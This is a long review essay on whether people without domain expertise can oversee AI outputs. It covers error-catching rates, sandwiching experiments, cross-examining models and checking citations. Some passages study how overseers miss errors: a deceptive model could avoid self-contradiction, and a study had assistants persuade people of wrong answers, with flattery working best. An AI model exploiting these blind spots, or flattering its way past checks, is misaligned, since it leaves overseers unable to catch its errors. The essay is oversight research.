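# Can people without domain expertise meaningfully oversee AI in that domain?

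## What it means to oversee work one cannot do oneself

Human oversight of AI means giving a person the job of monitoring what an AI system produces and the power to stop or correct the system when it goes wrong. Lawmakers, hospitals and companies rely on this as a safeguard, and they usually assume the overseer knows the work. According to *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), overseers are typically domain experts or people trained in how AI systems fail. But the person who signs off is often neither, such as a manager who acts on a statistical analysis she could not have run, or a founder who ships code he cannot read.

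A hospital administrator trained in finance might have to approve an AI-drafted dosing protocol for a blood thinner. The protocol sets a starting dose by body weight, lowers the dose for patients with weak kidneys, and lists the blood results that should prompt a change. She can follow every sentence, but she cannot tell whether the reduction for weak kidneys should be a quarter or a half. The hospital will still act on her decision, and patients may bleed if the figure is wrong.

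She is the overseer, the person who must accept, reject or correct the AI's output and has the authority to do so. She is also a non-expert, meaning someone who could not reliably do the task, or recognise a good result, without help. That definition leaves open how much different kinds of help, such as a test on past patients, a second AI system or a pharmacist's advice, can add to what she knows.

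### What makes oversight effective

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, agreed criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, requiring a signature on the protocol is effective only if it reduces harm to patients.

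They distinguish three grades of effectiveness, from easiest to hardest. In handover, a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person overrides bad outputs and leaves good ones alone well enough that the person and the AI do better together than either would separately. For a non-expert, however, handover is not the easiest grade. The administrator cannot take over writing a dosing protocol, so handover is open to her only if she has somebody to hand the work to.

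In the same framework, monitoring requires that the relevant cues be available and that the overseer notice them and interpret them correctly. Intervening requires the authority and skill to act, and a feasible action. The administrator has the authority and can get any document in the hospital. Her trouble is mostly with interpretation, since she can see the kidney figure but doesn't know what it means.

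Oversight is also a different job from the one the AI is doing. Gaube and colleagues distinguish a task layer, where the work is done, from an oversight layer, where it is monitored. In their example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans, a senior radiologist audits individual diagnoses, which comes close to doing the task again. A clinical safety officer watches for drift in the system's performance over time, which doesn't require reading each scan. If overseeing always meant redoing the work, a non-expert could never do it, and an expert would save little time by using the AI. But an overseer like the safety officer still has to pick out bad outputs somehow, and one can measure how well they do so.

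### Catches and false alarms

Two rates describe an overseer's decisions. The catch rate is the share of the AI's wrong outputs that the overseer rejects, and the false alarm rate is the share of its correct outputs that she rejects. Both are necessary. A test that scores only the errors people catch "rewards suspicion", as *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) puts it, because anyone can reach a perfect catch rate by rejecting everything.

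Overall accuracy does not show either rate. Suppose an AI system gives 1,000 dosing recommendations and 900 are right. An overseer who approves all of them without reading scores 90%, but her catch rate is zero. That 90% is the deference baseline, the accuracy of accepting everything the AI says. An overseer who reads carefully and makes changes may well score lower.

A short formula shows when. Let p be the AI's accuracy, f the false alarm rate, c the catch rate, and r the share of caught errors that somebody then repairs. Correct outputs survive review with probability 1 − f and contribute p(1 − f). Wrong outputs become right only if the overseer catches them and the repair succeeds, which contributes (1 − p)cr. So:

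final accuracy = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)cr

This assumes that every correct answer the overseer overturns becomes a wrong one. Review beats deference when the errors it repairs, (1 − p)cr, outnumber the good answers it spoils, pf. Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the break-even point:

p* = cr / (cr + f)

The overseer improves on the AI's results below the break-even point, p*, and makes them worse above it. For an overseer who rejects at random, c equals f, so p* is 50% even if her repairs are perfect.

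*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) provides realistic values for the catch rate and the false alarm rate. It tested an AI judge that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten dimensions on their own, then saw the AI's scores and reasons and recorded how far they agreed. The researchers had warned them that the assistant could be wrong, but not that some scores had been altered by at least two points on a five-point scale. The catch rate on the 26 valid planted errors was 44%, and the false alarm rate on 80 scores that were about right was 10%. Raters caught larger errors more often, with catch rates of 29% for two-point errors, 41% for three-point errors and 55% for four-point errors.

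With c = 0.44, f = 0.10 and r = 1, the break-even point is 0.44/0.54, or about 81%. If only 60% of repairs succeed, it drops to about 73%.

| AI's accuracy (deference baseline) | After review, all repairs succeed | After review, 60% of repairs succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 71.6% | 64.6% |
| 70% | 76.2% | 70.9% |
| 80% | 80.8% | 77.3% |
| 90% | 85.4% | 83.6% |
| 95% | 87.7% | 86.8% |

If overseers with these rates replaced whatever they rejected, they would lower a 95% accurate system's accuracy to about 88%. This is only an illustration, because the raters in the experiment were revising their own earlier scores rather than the AI's. They seldom made revisions, doing so in 21% of ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was about right. The study therefore provides values for c and f but not for r.

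The 44% may also overstate how well a true non-expert would do, because Dong and colleagues dropped any planted error that only outside subject knowledge could expose. One case suggests that raters can miss errors that require such knowledge. A biology video placed the copying of DNA in the first stage of meiosis, when it actually happens before the cell starts to divide. The AI judge flagged the mistake, but all twelve raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct, and one remarked that they lacked the knowledge to judge it.

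The formula should have a separate term for repair because spotting a fault and fixing it are different skills. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of reviews in the US food-assistance programme, also models repair separately, though there the AI finds the errors and people correct them. When the assumed success rate of human correction was lowered from 100% to 60%, the number of jurisdictions that reached their error target through AI-flagged review alone fell from 21 to 17.

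The break-even point depends on how readily the overseer rejects work as well as on how well she tells good work from bad. Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick signals out of noise, measures the second ability separately as d′ = z(c) − z(f), where c is the catch rate, f is the false alarm rate, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. The EduPanel raters have a d′ of roughly 1.1. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study in which the overseers were themselves language models, gives the example of a 99% catch rate with a 58% false alarm rate. That is a d′ of about 2.1, far better than the raters', but the break-even point is only 63% because such an overseer rejects more than half of the good work. With the same d′ and a 10% false alarm rate, it would catch about 80% of errors and break even at 89%. The paper also counts "right-reason"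 hits, in which the overseer names the actual fault, because a generally suspicious overseer will catch some errors by luck.

People often reject good advice. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten datasets of yes-or-no judgments, with over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people ranging from dermatologists to online recruits. The AI contradicted the person's own judgment in about a third of cases, and it was right in roughly 62% of those conflicts. People rejected its advice 80% of the time when it was wrong and 66% of the time when it was correct. In yes-or-no tasks r equals 1, since rejecting the wrong answer leaves only the right one, and the formula then gives a break-even AI accuracy of about 55%. The AI was right more often than that, so averaged over the ten datasets, people would have done better in these conflicts by always accepting its advice.

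The same is true in lie detection, where laypeople have almost no skill of their own. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 members of the public a lie-detection model's verdicts and let them make the final judgment. Some saw a model that was right 89% of the time, others one that was right 54% of the time. Letting people decide either reduced accuracy or made no difference. They departed from the model's verdicts more when it was more confident, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying.

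### Blocking is not replacing

The formula is a harsh measure of the overseer because it counts every false alarm as a new error. That fits someone who replaces the AI's dose with her own, but the administrator would more likely leave the old protocol in force or send the draft to a pharmacist. A false alarm would then cause a delay and take up a few hours of someone's time.

If an AI system is right 95% of the time, an overseer with the EduPanel rates blocks 22 of the 50 wrong outputs in every 1,000, along with 95 of the 950 right ones. Her blocking does more good than harm if stopping one error matters more than avoiding about 4.3 needless blocks. That could easily be true when the output concerns a blood thinner, but it almost certainly isn't for the wording of a marketing email.

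*READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyzes systems that send doubtful outputs to a human reviewer. Such a system's reliability is the share of outputs accepted automatically times their accuracy, plus the share sent for review times the reviewer's success rate. The paper tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, using each agent's stated confidence to decide which cases needed review. Two agents with almost identical accuracy, 72.8% and 72.5%, needed human review of 39.2% and 29.6% of cases, respectively, to reach the same 76% reliability target. The second needed less review because its confidence better separated its good work from its bad. The calculation can use an assumed success rate for the reviewer, and the paper proposes reporting the lowest rate at which the system would still qualify. Before relying on a non-expert reviewer, one would want to check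 that her success rate is at least that high.

### Measuring what the overseer cannot know

To calculate a catch rate, somebody has to know which outputs were wrong. One solution is to plant errors. Another is sandwiching, a method from scalable oversight, the field that studies how weaker overseers can supervise more capable AI systems. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, and *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) developed it into an experimental design.

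The researchers choose a task on which the model is more capable than typical people but less capable than specialists. Non-experts then try to get reliable work out of the model. They can question it, compare its answers or retrain it, but they cannot consult the specialists or anything the specialists have written. The specialists judge the results only after the non-experts believe they have succeeded and stop. In Cotra's example, people with no clinical training try to make a language model give only sound medical advice without asking a clinician or reading the medical literature, and clinicians then judge the results.

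If the non-experts fail, the researchers change the method and run the experiment again. They want a method that works on the first attempt without specialists to check the result, as it would have to with a system that outperforms every specialist. Bowman and colleagues relaxed this design for their first trial, which used exam and reading questions. Participants could only chat with the model, not retrain it, and an existing answer key replaced the specialists. An answer key shows whether the final answer is right, but it gives a less precise idea than specialists would of how much better the model could have done under expert supervision.

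### What people and AI achieve together

A larger body of experiments compares people, AI systems and the two combined. The best-known summary is dated but influential. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 measured effects. In more than 95% of the human–AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, as an overseer would. On average, the combination performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI.

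The average combines gains in some experiments with losses in others. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface and the same AI accuracy on different tasks. On bird photographs, people scored 81%, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgment. If they are right, non-experts would tend to be worse at knowing when to overrule the AI.

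Later work has complicated this result without overturning it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction when limited to studies from 2022–23. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and code the studies. Across 1,955 effects from 420 papers, people with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of those effects came with a measurement of the AI alone, and there the combination trailed whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. That subset is small and may be unrepresentative, and the human audits of the automated coding were also small.

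There are exceptions. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o, now an old model, outperformed GPT-4o alone, which the paper attributes to active questioning, error-checking and well-judged reliance. The experiments in the 2024 analysis may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind that analysis and found that only ten told participants whether their answers were right. When participants got both this feedback and an explanation from the AI, the combination tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone. With explanations but no feedback, it clearly did worse. This is a correlation, because no study had varied feedback experimentally, but it fits the hotel-review result, since people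 who never learn the outcome have little basis for deciding whom to trust.

### When the specialist falls behind

Expertise is therefore relative to the AI being overseen. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* reports that human experts correctly answer about 65% of GPQA, a set of doctoral-level science questions, while the leading model of 2026 answers about 94%. Sandwiching requires experts who outperform the model to grade the results, and tasks like these no longer have such experts.

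Medicine offers early evidence that AI can outperform the experts expected to oversee it. In a 2024 trial reviewed in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning, doctors without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that a randomised trial published in 2026 again failed to show that doctors working with an AI system outperformed the system alone. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) notes the irony of having people oversee AI that is supposed to overcome their own imperfections.

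Where AI outperforms specialists, they face the same problem as an administrator without their expertise. They can read the output and have the authority to refuse it, but their disagreement is no longer good evidence that it is wrong. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians at three levels of seniority diagnosed ear conditions from images, then saw an AI system's recommendation. When they disagreed with it, their final diagnosis was right 95.9% of the time if they changed their minds and 31.7% of the time if they overruled it. Professors of otology overruled it more readily than their juniors, and were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they did.

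## Checking the AI's answer directly

An overseer's simplest option is to check the AI's answer herself, without test data, a second AI system or an expert colleague. She can read it for contradictions, question the model about it, and look up its claims.

She can catch some errors by reading the answer for contradictions, asking the question in different ways to see whether the answer changes, and comparing claims with sources she can find and understand. She will miss an error that is consistent with the rest of the answer, stays the same under questioning and conflicts with nothing she knows how to look up. The kidney figure in the dosing protocol could easily be such an error.

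### Reading for contradictions

People can spot some contradictions without domain knowledge. The protocol's text might call for a lower dose in patients with weak kidneys while its table gives them the full dose, or a weekly total might not match seven daily doses. The administrator, who trained in finance, can tell that at least one of two conflicting statements is false and send the draft back without knowing which.

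She learns much less from finding no contradictions. A protocol that halves the dose throughout is consistent, but still wrong if the dose should be cut by a quarter. Asking the model to explain its answer gives her more text to check for contradictions, but *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) notes that a model's explanation doesn't necessarily describe how it arrived at the answer.

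A single step of a long argument is easier to judge than the whole. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier experiments that split arguments into steps and showed each judge only one. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable.

### Questioning the model

The sandwiching trial by Bowman and colleagues provided the first hopeful evidence for questioning the model. Participants answered four-option questions from two sets. MMLU is drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, while QuALITY contains questions about stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little to read the story. They could restart their conversation with the model at any point, and they saw the correct answer after each question.

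| Percentage correct | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model, asked directly | 57.2 | 59.2 |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| People questioning the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0 | 93.5 |

People who questioned the model beat the deference baseline by about ten percentage points, even when that baseline was the model's best score. The sample was tiny, though, with four people per task. The researchers had dropped one person from each group of five because they scored too high without help (84% and 89%) to count as non-experts.

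According to their notes, participants asked for facts and definitions before asking the question itself, so that a wrong answer would not influence what came next. They gave the model each option as a separate true-or-false statement, restarting between statements, and looked for inconsistencies. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it.

Their confidence rose along with their accuracy, and on the exam questions they ended up overconfident. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, but they scored only 75%. Even when the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

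One example shows how the true-or-false tactic can fail. The question was which leadership style produced the most work in a 1939 experiment, and the correct answer was authoritarian. The participant asked the model about two of the options in separate conversations. It rejected "laissez-faire" and said that the democratic group had been the most productive. It then rejected "authoritarian" too, this time naming "participative" leadership as the most productive. The participant chose "democratic". A very alert reader might have noticed that the label had changed, but neither reply pointed to the right answer.

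### What the gain was made of

*Confirmation bias*, by Gabriel Recchia and colleagues, reanalyzes these transcripts in a way that makes the result look less encouraging. Participants sent an average of 5.6 messages when they got the answer wrong and 4.5 when they got it right, and they did best when they sent none. One might expect longer conversations to end better if cross-examination had produced the gain on the exam questions. In a replication with a stronger model, the averages were 5.8 messages for wrong answers and 3.6 for right ones.

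Recchia and colleagues suggest that people were answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. Hard questions also lead to longer conversations, so the correlation doesn't show that questioning the model did harm. But the gain alone is no longer good evidence that questioning the model helped.

A rough calculation shows how far the simpler strategy could go. Suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. A score of 57.2% then means that they know about 43% of the answers. If they recognise which ones those are, and accept the model's direct answer on the other 57%, where it is again right 57.2% of the time, they will score:

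0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 ≈ 75.6%

The participants scored 75.4%. Such a close match is partly luck, since real knowledge doesn't divide neatly into knowing and guessing. Still, the strategy could account for the whole gain without anybody spotting an error by questioning the model. It also stops working once the model knows everything the person knows, and a non-expert starts in that position.

On the story questions, by contrast, the reanalysis found no link between the length of a conversation and its success. Participants had not read the stories, so they had little knowledge of their own to contribute, but they could search the text for any phrase the model quoted. These results are the trial's better evidence that non-experts can check an answer, though the checking depended on having a source to check against.

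### Questioning without knowledge of one's own

In their Study 1, Recchia and colleagues chose questions on which participants would have almost nothing to contribute. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four two-option questions: one on contract law, one on the law of evidence, one on medicine and one on the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. Participants first answered alone, then questioned GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model. They had the tactics from the earlier trial as guidance but no access to the web. The researchers selected the questions so that the model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

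People scored 55% alone, slightly above the 50% expected from guessing, and 71% after questioning the model. Accepting the model's direct answers would have given them 75%. Offering a possible £6 bonus made no difference. Half of the participants read the model's arguments for both options before they began. This didn't reliably improve their scores overall, although they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

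Each of the 192 participants faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of them got it right in the end, so the catch rate was 37.5%. Given the overall score of 71%, the false alarm rate must have been about 18%. The break-even point is then 0.375/(0.375 + 0.18), or roughly 68%. The model was more accurate than that, so people's corrections lowered accuracy on balance.

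However, participants did not simply follow the model. After the conversation, the odds they gave its direct answer had risen about 4.5-fold when that answer was right and 2.2-fold when it was wrong. The researchers read all 72 conversations in which people had resisted a wrong answer to see how they had done it. In 20 of them, the model had given the right answer this time and stuck with it. Four participants seem to have entered the opposite of what they meant, one had broken the rules by looking up the answer, one already knew it, and six had learned nothing useful.

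In the remaining 40 of the 192 conversations, about a fifth, the participant uncovered something. Mostly they got the model to contradict itself, which lowered their confidence in its answer. Some pieced together the right answer from replies to several questions, and some did both.

These 40 cases show that a person with no legal or medical training can sometimes expose an error by conversation alone. But the method relies on the model being weak enough that it is close to guessing, so that rephrasing a question can easily change its answer. A model with consistent false beliefs about the subject would give the same wrong answer each time, and a competently deceptive model would avoid contradicting itself. Either would leave the questioner more confident than before. Recchia and colleagues therefore expect looking for contradictions to work less well as models improve.

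The researchers also tried to reproduce each participant's skill by giving GPT-3.5 that person's conversations as examples and telling it to imitate their style of questioning on 72 new questions. GPT-3.5 normally scored 75% on these questions, and no one's style raised the score by the ten points needed for the bonus. The best result was 84.9%, from a participant who had held unusually long conversations. The researchers think the extra exchanges mainly let the model reconsider its answer, much as an instruction to reason step by step would. Today's leading models already reason at length before they answer, so extending the conversation probably helps less.

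### When a question counts as evidence

Zhang and colleagues propose that a question to the model should change the overseer's mind only if it has a known chance of exposing an error when there is one, no matter how the model replies. Asking "Are you sure?" doesn't meet this test, and neither does asking for clarification, although the reply may suggest something to check.

One example is a conference organiser who has to decide whether an AI-made schedule is free of conflicts. She picks one of its requirements at random, such as a speaker's available hours, and compares the schedule with her records. If the schedule has J requirements and violates at least one, each random check has at least a 1/J chance of finding a violation. The model's arguments cannot change the result, because she picks the requirement and keeps the records herself.

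This gives more protection when errors are widespread. Say there are 50 requirements and the organiser checks 12 of them. If the schedule violates ten of the 50, she will find a violation about 95% of the time. If it violates only one, her chance is 24%, and to be certain of finding it she must check all 50.

More checking also makes her more likely to reject a sound schedule by mistake. Suppose she misreads an entry in 2% of checks on a sound schedule and, as the paper's procedure requires, rejects the schedule as soon as a check fails. With 12 checks she will reject about a fifth of sound schedules, and with 50 checks nearly two thirds. In practice she would look again before rejecting anything, which helps a great deal when the check is as simple as comparing two entries. The paper's simulations used only language models, so they don't show how reliably people would carry out such checks.

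The administrator has neither a list of requirements nor records to check the dosing protocol against. If she asks the model about the kidney figure five times and gets the same answer, she learns that the answer is stable, but she doesn't know how likely a wrong answer is to be equally stable.

### Getting the right answer out of the model

Before non-experts can check a model's answer to a problem of their own, they have to describe the problem properly, and they may not know which details matter. Bean and colleagues studied this in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025), a randomised experiment with 1,298 members of the public. Participants read descriptions of medical situations and had to say which condition might be responsible and what to do, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three language models (GPT-4o,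 Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever source they liked.

When the researchers gave the full descriptions straight to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the control group. Users often left important symptoms out of their conversations with the models, and often failed to include a model's correct suggestion in their final answer.

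The deference baseline for naming the condition was very high, but people could not reach it. They would have done far better by pasting the whole description into the model and copying its reply. All three models are now old, and a model that asks better follow-up questions might narrow the gap, but it would not help a user who sees several possible conditions in the reply and has no basis for choosing among them.

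### Looking up the claims

Looking up a claim avoids the main weakness of questioning, since the evidence comes from outside the model. In Study 2, the main experiment in *Confirmation bias*, participants could use the web and had plenty of time. The researchers hired 106 freelancers in Britain who had passed a shorter version of the task, and gave each 48 two-option questions over several weeks. The subjects were again contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban.

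For each question, participants first estimated the probability of each option. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasons, knowing that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time", and estimated the probabilities again. They gave their final estimates after about 20 minutes of online research without any AI tools. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. For a Lojban translation, the list included looking up the exact meanings of the two verbs that distinguished the options.

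GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Participants with the research questions scored 73%, and those without scored 74%. Participants spent about 20 minutes on each question and were paid $17.50 for it, but they did no better than if they had accepted every GPT-4 answer.

Research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Confidence rose less when the answer was wrong, so the research did help people tell good answers from bad. Confidence in wrong answers rose even among the 39 participants in the second wave, who earned an extra $15 for every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek out and favour evidence for what one already believes. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, would have a similar effect.

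Participants' accounts suggest that many accepted wrong answers because they had looked for something that contradicted the AI, found nothing, and taken this as support. One who had accepted a wrong answer about hearsay wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

Finding nothing wrong is some evidence in the AI's favour, but how much depends on how good the search was. Suppose someone starts out 75% sure of the AI's answer (odds of 3 to 1), and her research would expose a wrong answer 20% of the time and never discredit a right one. If she finds nothing wrong, the odds should rise to 3/0.8, or 3.75 to 1, which makes her 79% sure. If her research would expose 90% of wrong answers, the same result should make her 97% sure. A specialist often knows which kind of search she has done, but a non-expert can easily mistake a weak search for a strong one because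 she doesn't know what she would have found if she had known where to look.

The AI's suggested research questions were supposed to help with this, but for the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, domain experts judged that only 39% of its suggestions would point a non-expert towards the right answer. Among those GPT-4 marked as high priority, the figure was 55%. In the first wave of participants, people who received the suggestions did slightly worse than people who didn't, perhaps because they worked through the list instead of thinking about what could be wrong.

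A comparison group of ten people answered the same 48 questions using only web research, without seeing the AI's answers, and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, better than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer first lowers accuracy. But the two high scores show that some people could answer most of the questions from the web, which makes a lack of sources a less likely explanation for the others' results.

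The researchers are cautious about generalizing their results. They tested simple methods on two-option questions with models that are now old, and they expect confirmation bias to matter less where answers are easier to evaluate. In open consultancy, the person simply weighs the case for the answer the AI chose. The researchers knew of no published method that had beaten this in a test with human judges and a leading model.

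Giving people the sources with the answer doesn't remove the problem, even for professionals. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors who assess skin conditions made 736 pairs of decisions with a model that cited passages from its sources. They weren't told in the invitation that some of the answers and citations were wrong. The doctors became more accurate overall, but they also relied on the model when they shouldn't have.

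The administrator would face a similar difficulty if she looked up the blood thinner. The drug's official label is public and may well give the dose for patients with weak kidneys. But labels for several blood thinners define weak kidneys by creatinine clearance, while laboratory reports commonly give the estimated filtration rate. The two measures can put the same patient on different sides of a cut-off, so she could find the right page, see a matching number and still approve a protocol that applies it to the wrong patients.

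### Fabricated court citations

People can check some claims without understanding the subject. For example, a legal brief cites earlier court decisions by name and reference, so a non-lawyer can look up whether each one exists. Language models sometimes invent these decisions. Hicks (2026) recounts in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* that a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers in 2023 for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

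Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with AI hallucinations in legal filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800, over a third, involve licensed lawyers.

A free check would have prevented many of these cases. The Free Law Project, the American non-profit for which Hicks writes, runs an online tool that searches for the decision behind a citation. Software developers can use a related service to compare every citation in a brief with more than 18 million on record. People representing themselves may not know that AI invents cases or that such tools exist. The lawyers were trained to find and read decisions, but they filed anyway. Catching errors like these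 depends more on whether the overseer checks the citations than on how much she knows.

The database cannot show how often people skip the check. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, so it omits fake citations that nobody noticed. Many filings are also written with AI. Stanford researchers found signs of AI use in more than a third of this year's civil suits in two Californian counties, excluding debt collection, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026). Charlotin told Robert that he doesn't think there are that many cases, all things considered.

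New cases also fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin attributes most of the decline to better AI tools, which would mean that filers are receiving fewer fake citations rather than catching more of them. Filers still need to check citations, because even legal research systems that retrieve real documents before answering hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33% in a 2025 study cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). One American state is changing its court rules to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite exist.

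As invented cases become rarer, the errors that remain are harder for a layperson to find. Hicks describes the check that each kind of error requires. To catch a real case cited for something it doesn't say, someone has to read the decision carefully. To catch a decision that a later court has overturned, they need a citator, a service that tracks whether rulings still stand. The established citators require a paid subscription. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can catch an argument that gives away a point the client could have won. In its tests, the legal AI company Harvey found that even the strongest models sometimes make such needless concessions.

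People who know that a brief is faulty don't always check the rest of it. Masnick (Techdirt, June 2026) describes lawyers for an American campaign group whose brief cited fake cases and whose corrected version contained more of them. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the other side pointed out invented quotations, and the plaintiffs' lawyer then admitted having used AI to revise a brief without verifying the citations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the corrected brief dropped the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases. The cases were real, so looking up their names would not have exposed the false descriptions.

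## Why non-experts accept wrong answers

The lawyers who filed invented cases and the freelancers in *Confirmation bias* accepted wrong answers even though they had the means to check them. Some of the reasons lie in how people trust, search and read, and an overseer can improve those habits. Other reasons may lie in how developers train the models, which she can't control. If the people who score a model's answers during training cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing one, the errors that remain after training may be the ones those people miss.

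### Trust and search

Automation bias leads people to miss problems the machine didn't flag, or to follow its advice against other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found both errors in a simulated flight task (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than participants without one. Some followed the aid's wrong advice even when other indicators, which were always right, contradicted it.

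It can be reasonable for a non-expert to defer to an AI system. Someone who knows nothing about blood thinners, and whose AI system is right 90% of the time, does best to accept its answers unless she has evidence against them. She shows automation bias if she has such evidence and gives it too little weight. Confirmation bias, by contrast, can occur without a machine, because people tend to favour the first answer they get, whoever supplies it.

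In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), Jones, Wong and colleagues tested whether people eventually notice when an AI system keeps misleading them. They used two-option questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic, which were hard enough that students in a trial run averaged 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Participants discussed five questions with a language model, for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, so some participants had an assistant with a perfect record and others had one that had always been wrong.

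When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they learned whom to trust. The assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, and the one that had always been wrong persuaded them 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers conclude that the two assistants were equally persuasive. Trust also tended to start high and fall after bad experiences. The hospital administrator mostly lacks this kind of feedback. If the kidney figure in her protocol is wrong, she may find out months later, or never, because patients on blood thinners sometimes bleed even on the right dose.

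The machine's authority is probably only part of the explanation. When Jones and colleagues gave people only a hint stating the assistant's recommended answer, far fewer were persuaded than after a conversation. The arguments themselves therefore account for much of the effect. People also trusted language models more than human advisers, 83% against 65%, but that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the label from the quality of the arguments. Flattery was the tactic most strongly associated with success.

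### Reading quality as evidence

People often take fluent, detailed and confident writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject. With human writers this is reasonable up to a point, because it's hard to write a detailed dosing protocol without knowing something about dosing. The sign's usefulness depends on how much more often it accompanies right answers than wrong ones.

Suppose an overseer thinks an answer is 75% likely to be right, which is odds of 3 to 1, and then sees that it is fluent and detailed. If 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones are fluent and detailed, she should triple the odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. If 90% of wrong answers are fluent and detailed too, she should stay at 75%. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so their fluency is much closer to the second case. An overseer who trusts a model's fluency as much as she would a colleague's will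 be too confident.

Plain language creates a related problem, called the easiness effect. In *When science becomes too easy* (Scharrer, Rupieper and colleagues, 2017), laypeople read science articles written either for the public or for experts. They agreed more with the claims in the popular articles and were more confident in their own judgment of them. Simplifying a text makes it easier to understand but doesn't give readers the knowledge to evaluate it.

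An AI system can put technical statements into plain words on request, which can hide the need for an expert. An administrator reviewing a dosing protocol that refers to creatinine clearance might realise that she needs a pharmacist. If the instruction is instead "Halve the dose if the kidneys are weak", she may think she can approve it herself.

In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 300 people evaluate answers to medical questions. Some answers came from doctors on an online health platform. Others came from a language model, and physicians had sorted these into high and low accuracy. Participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid and trustworthy than the doctors' answers, and the inaccurate AI answers as about equal to the doctors'.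 They also showed a high tendency to follow the inaccurate advice.

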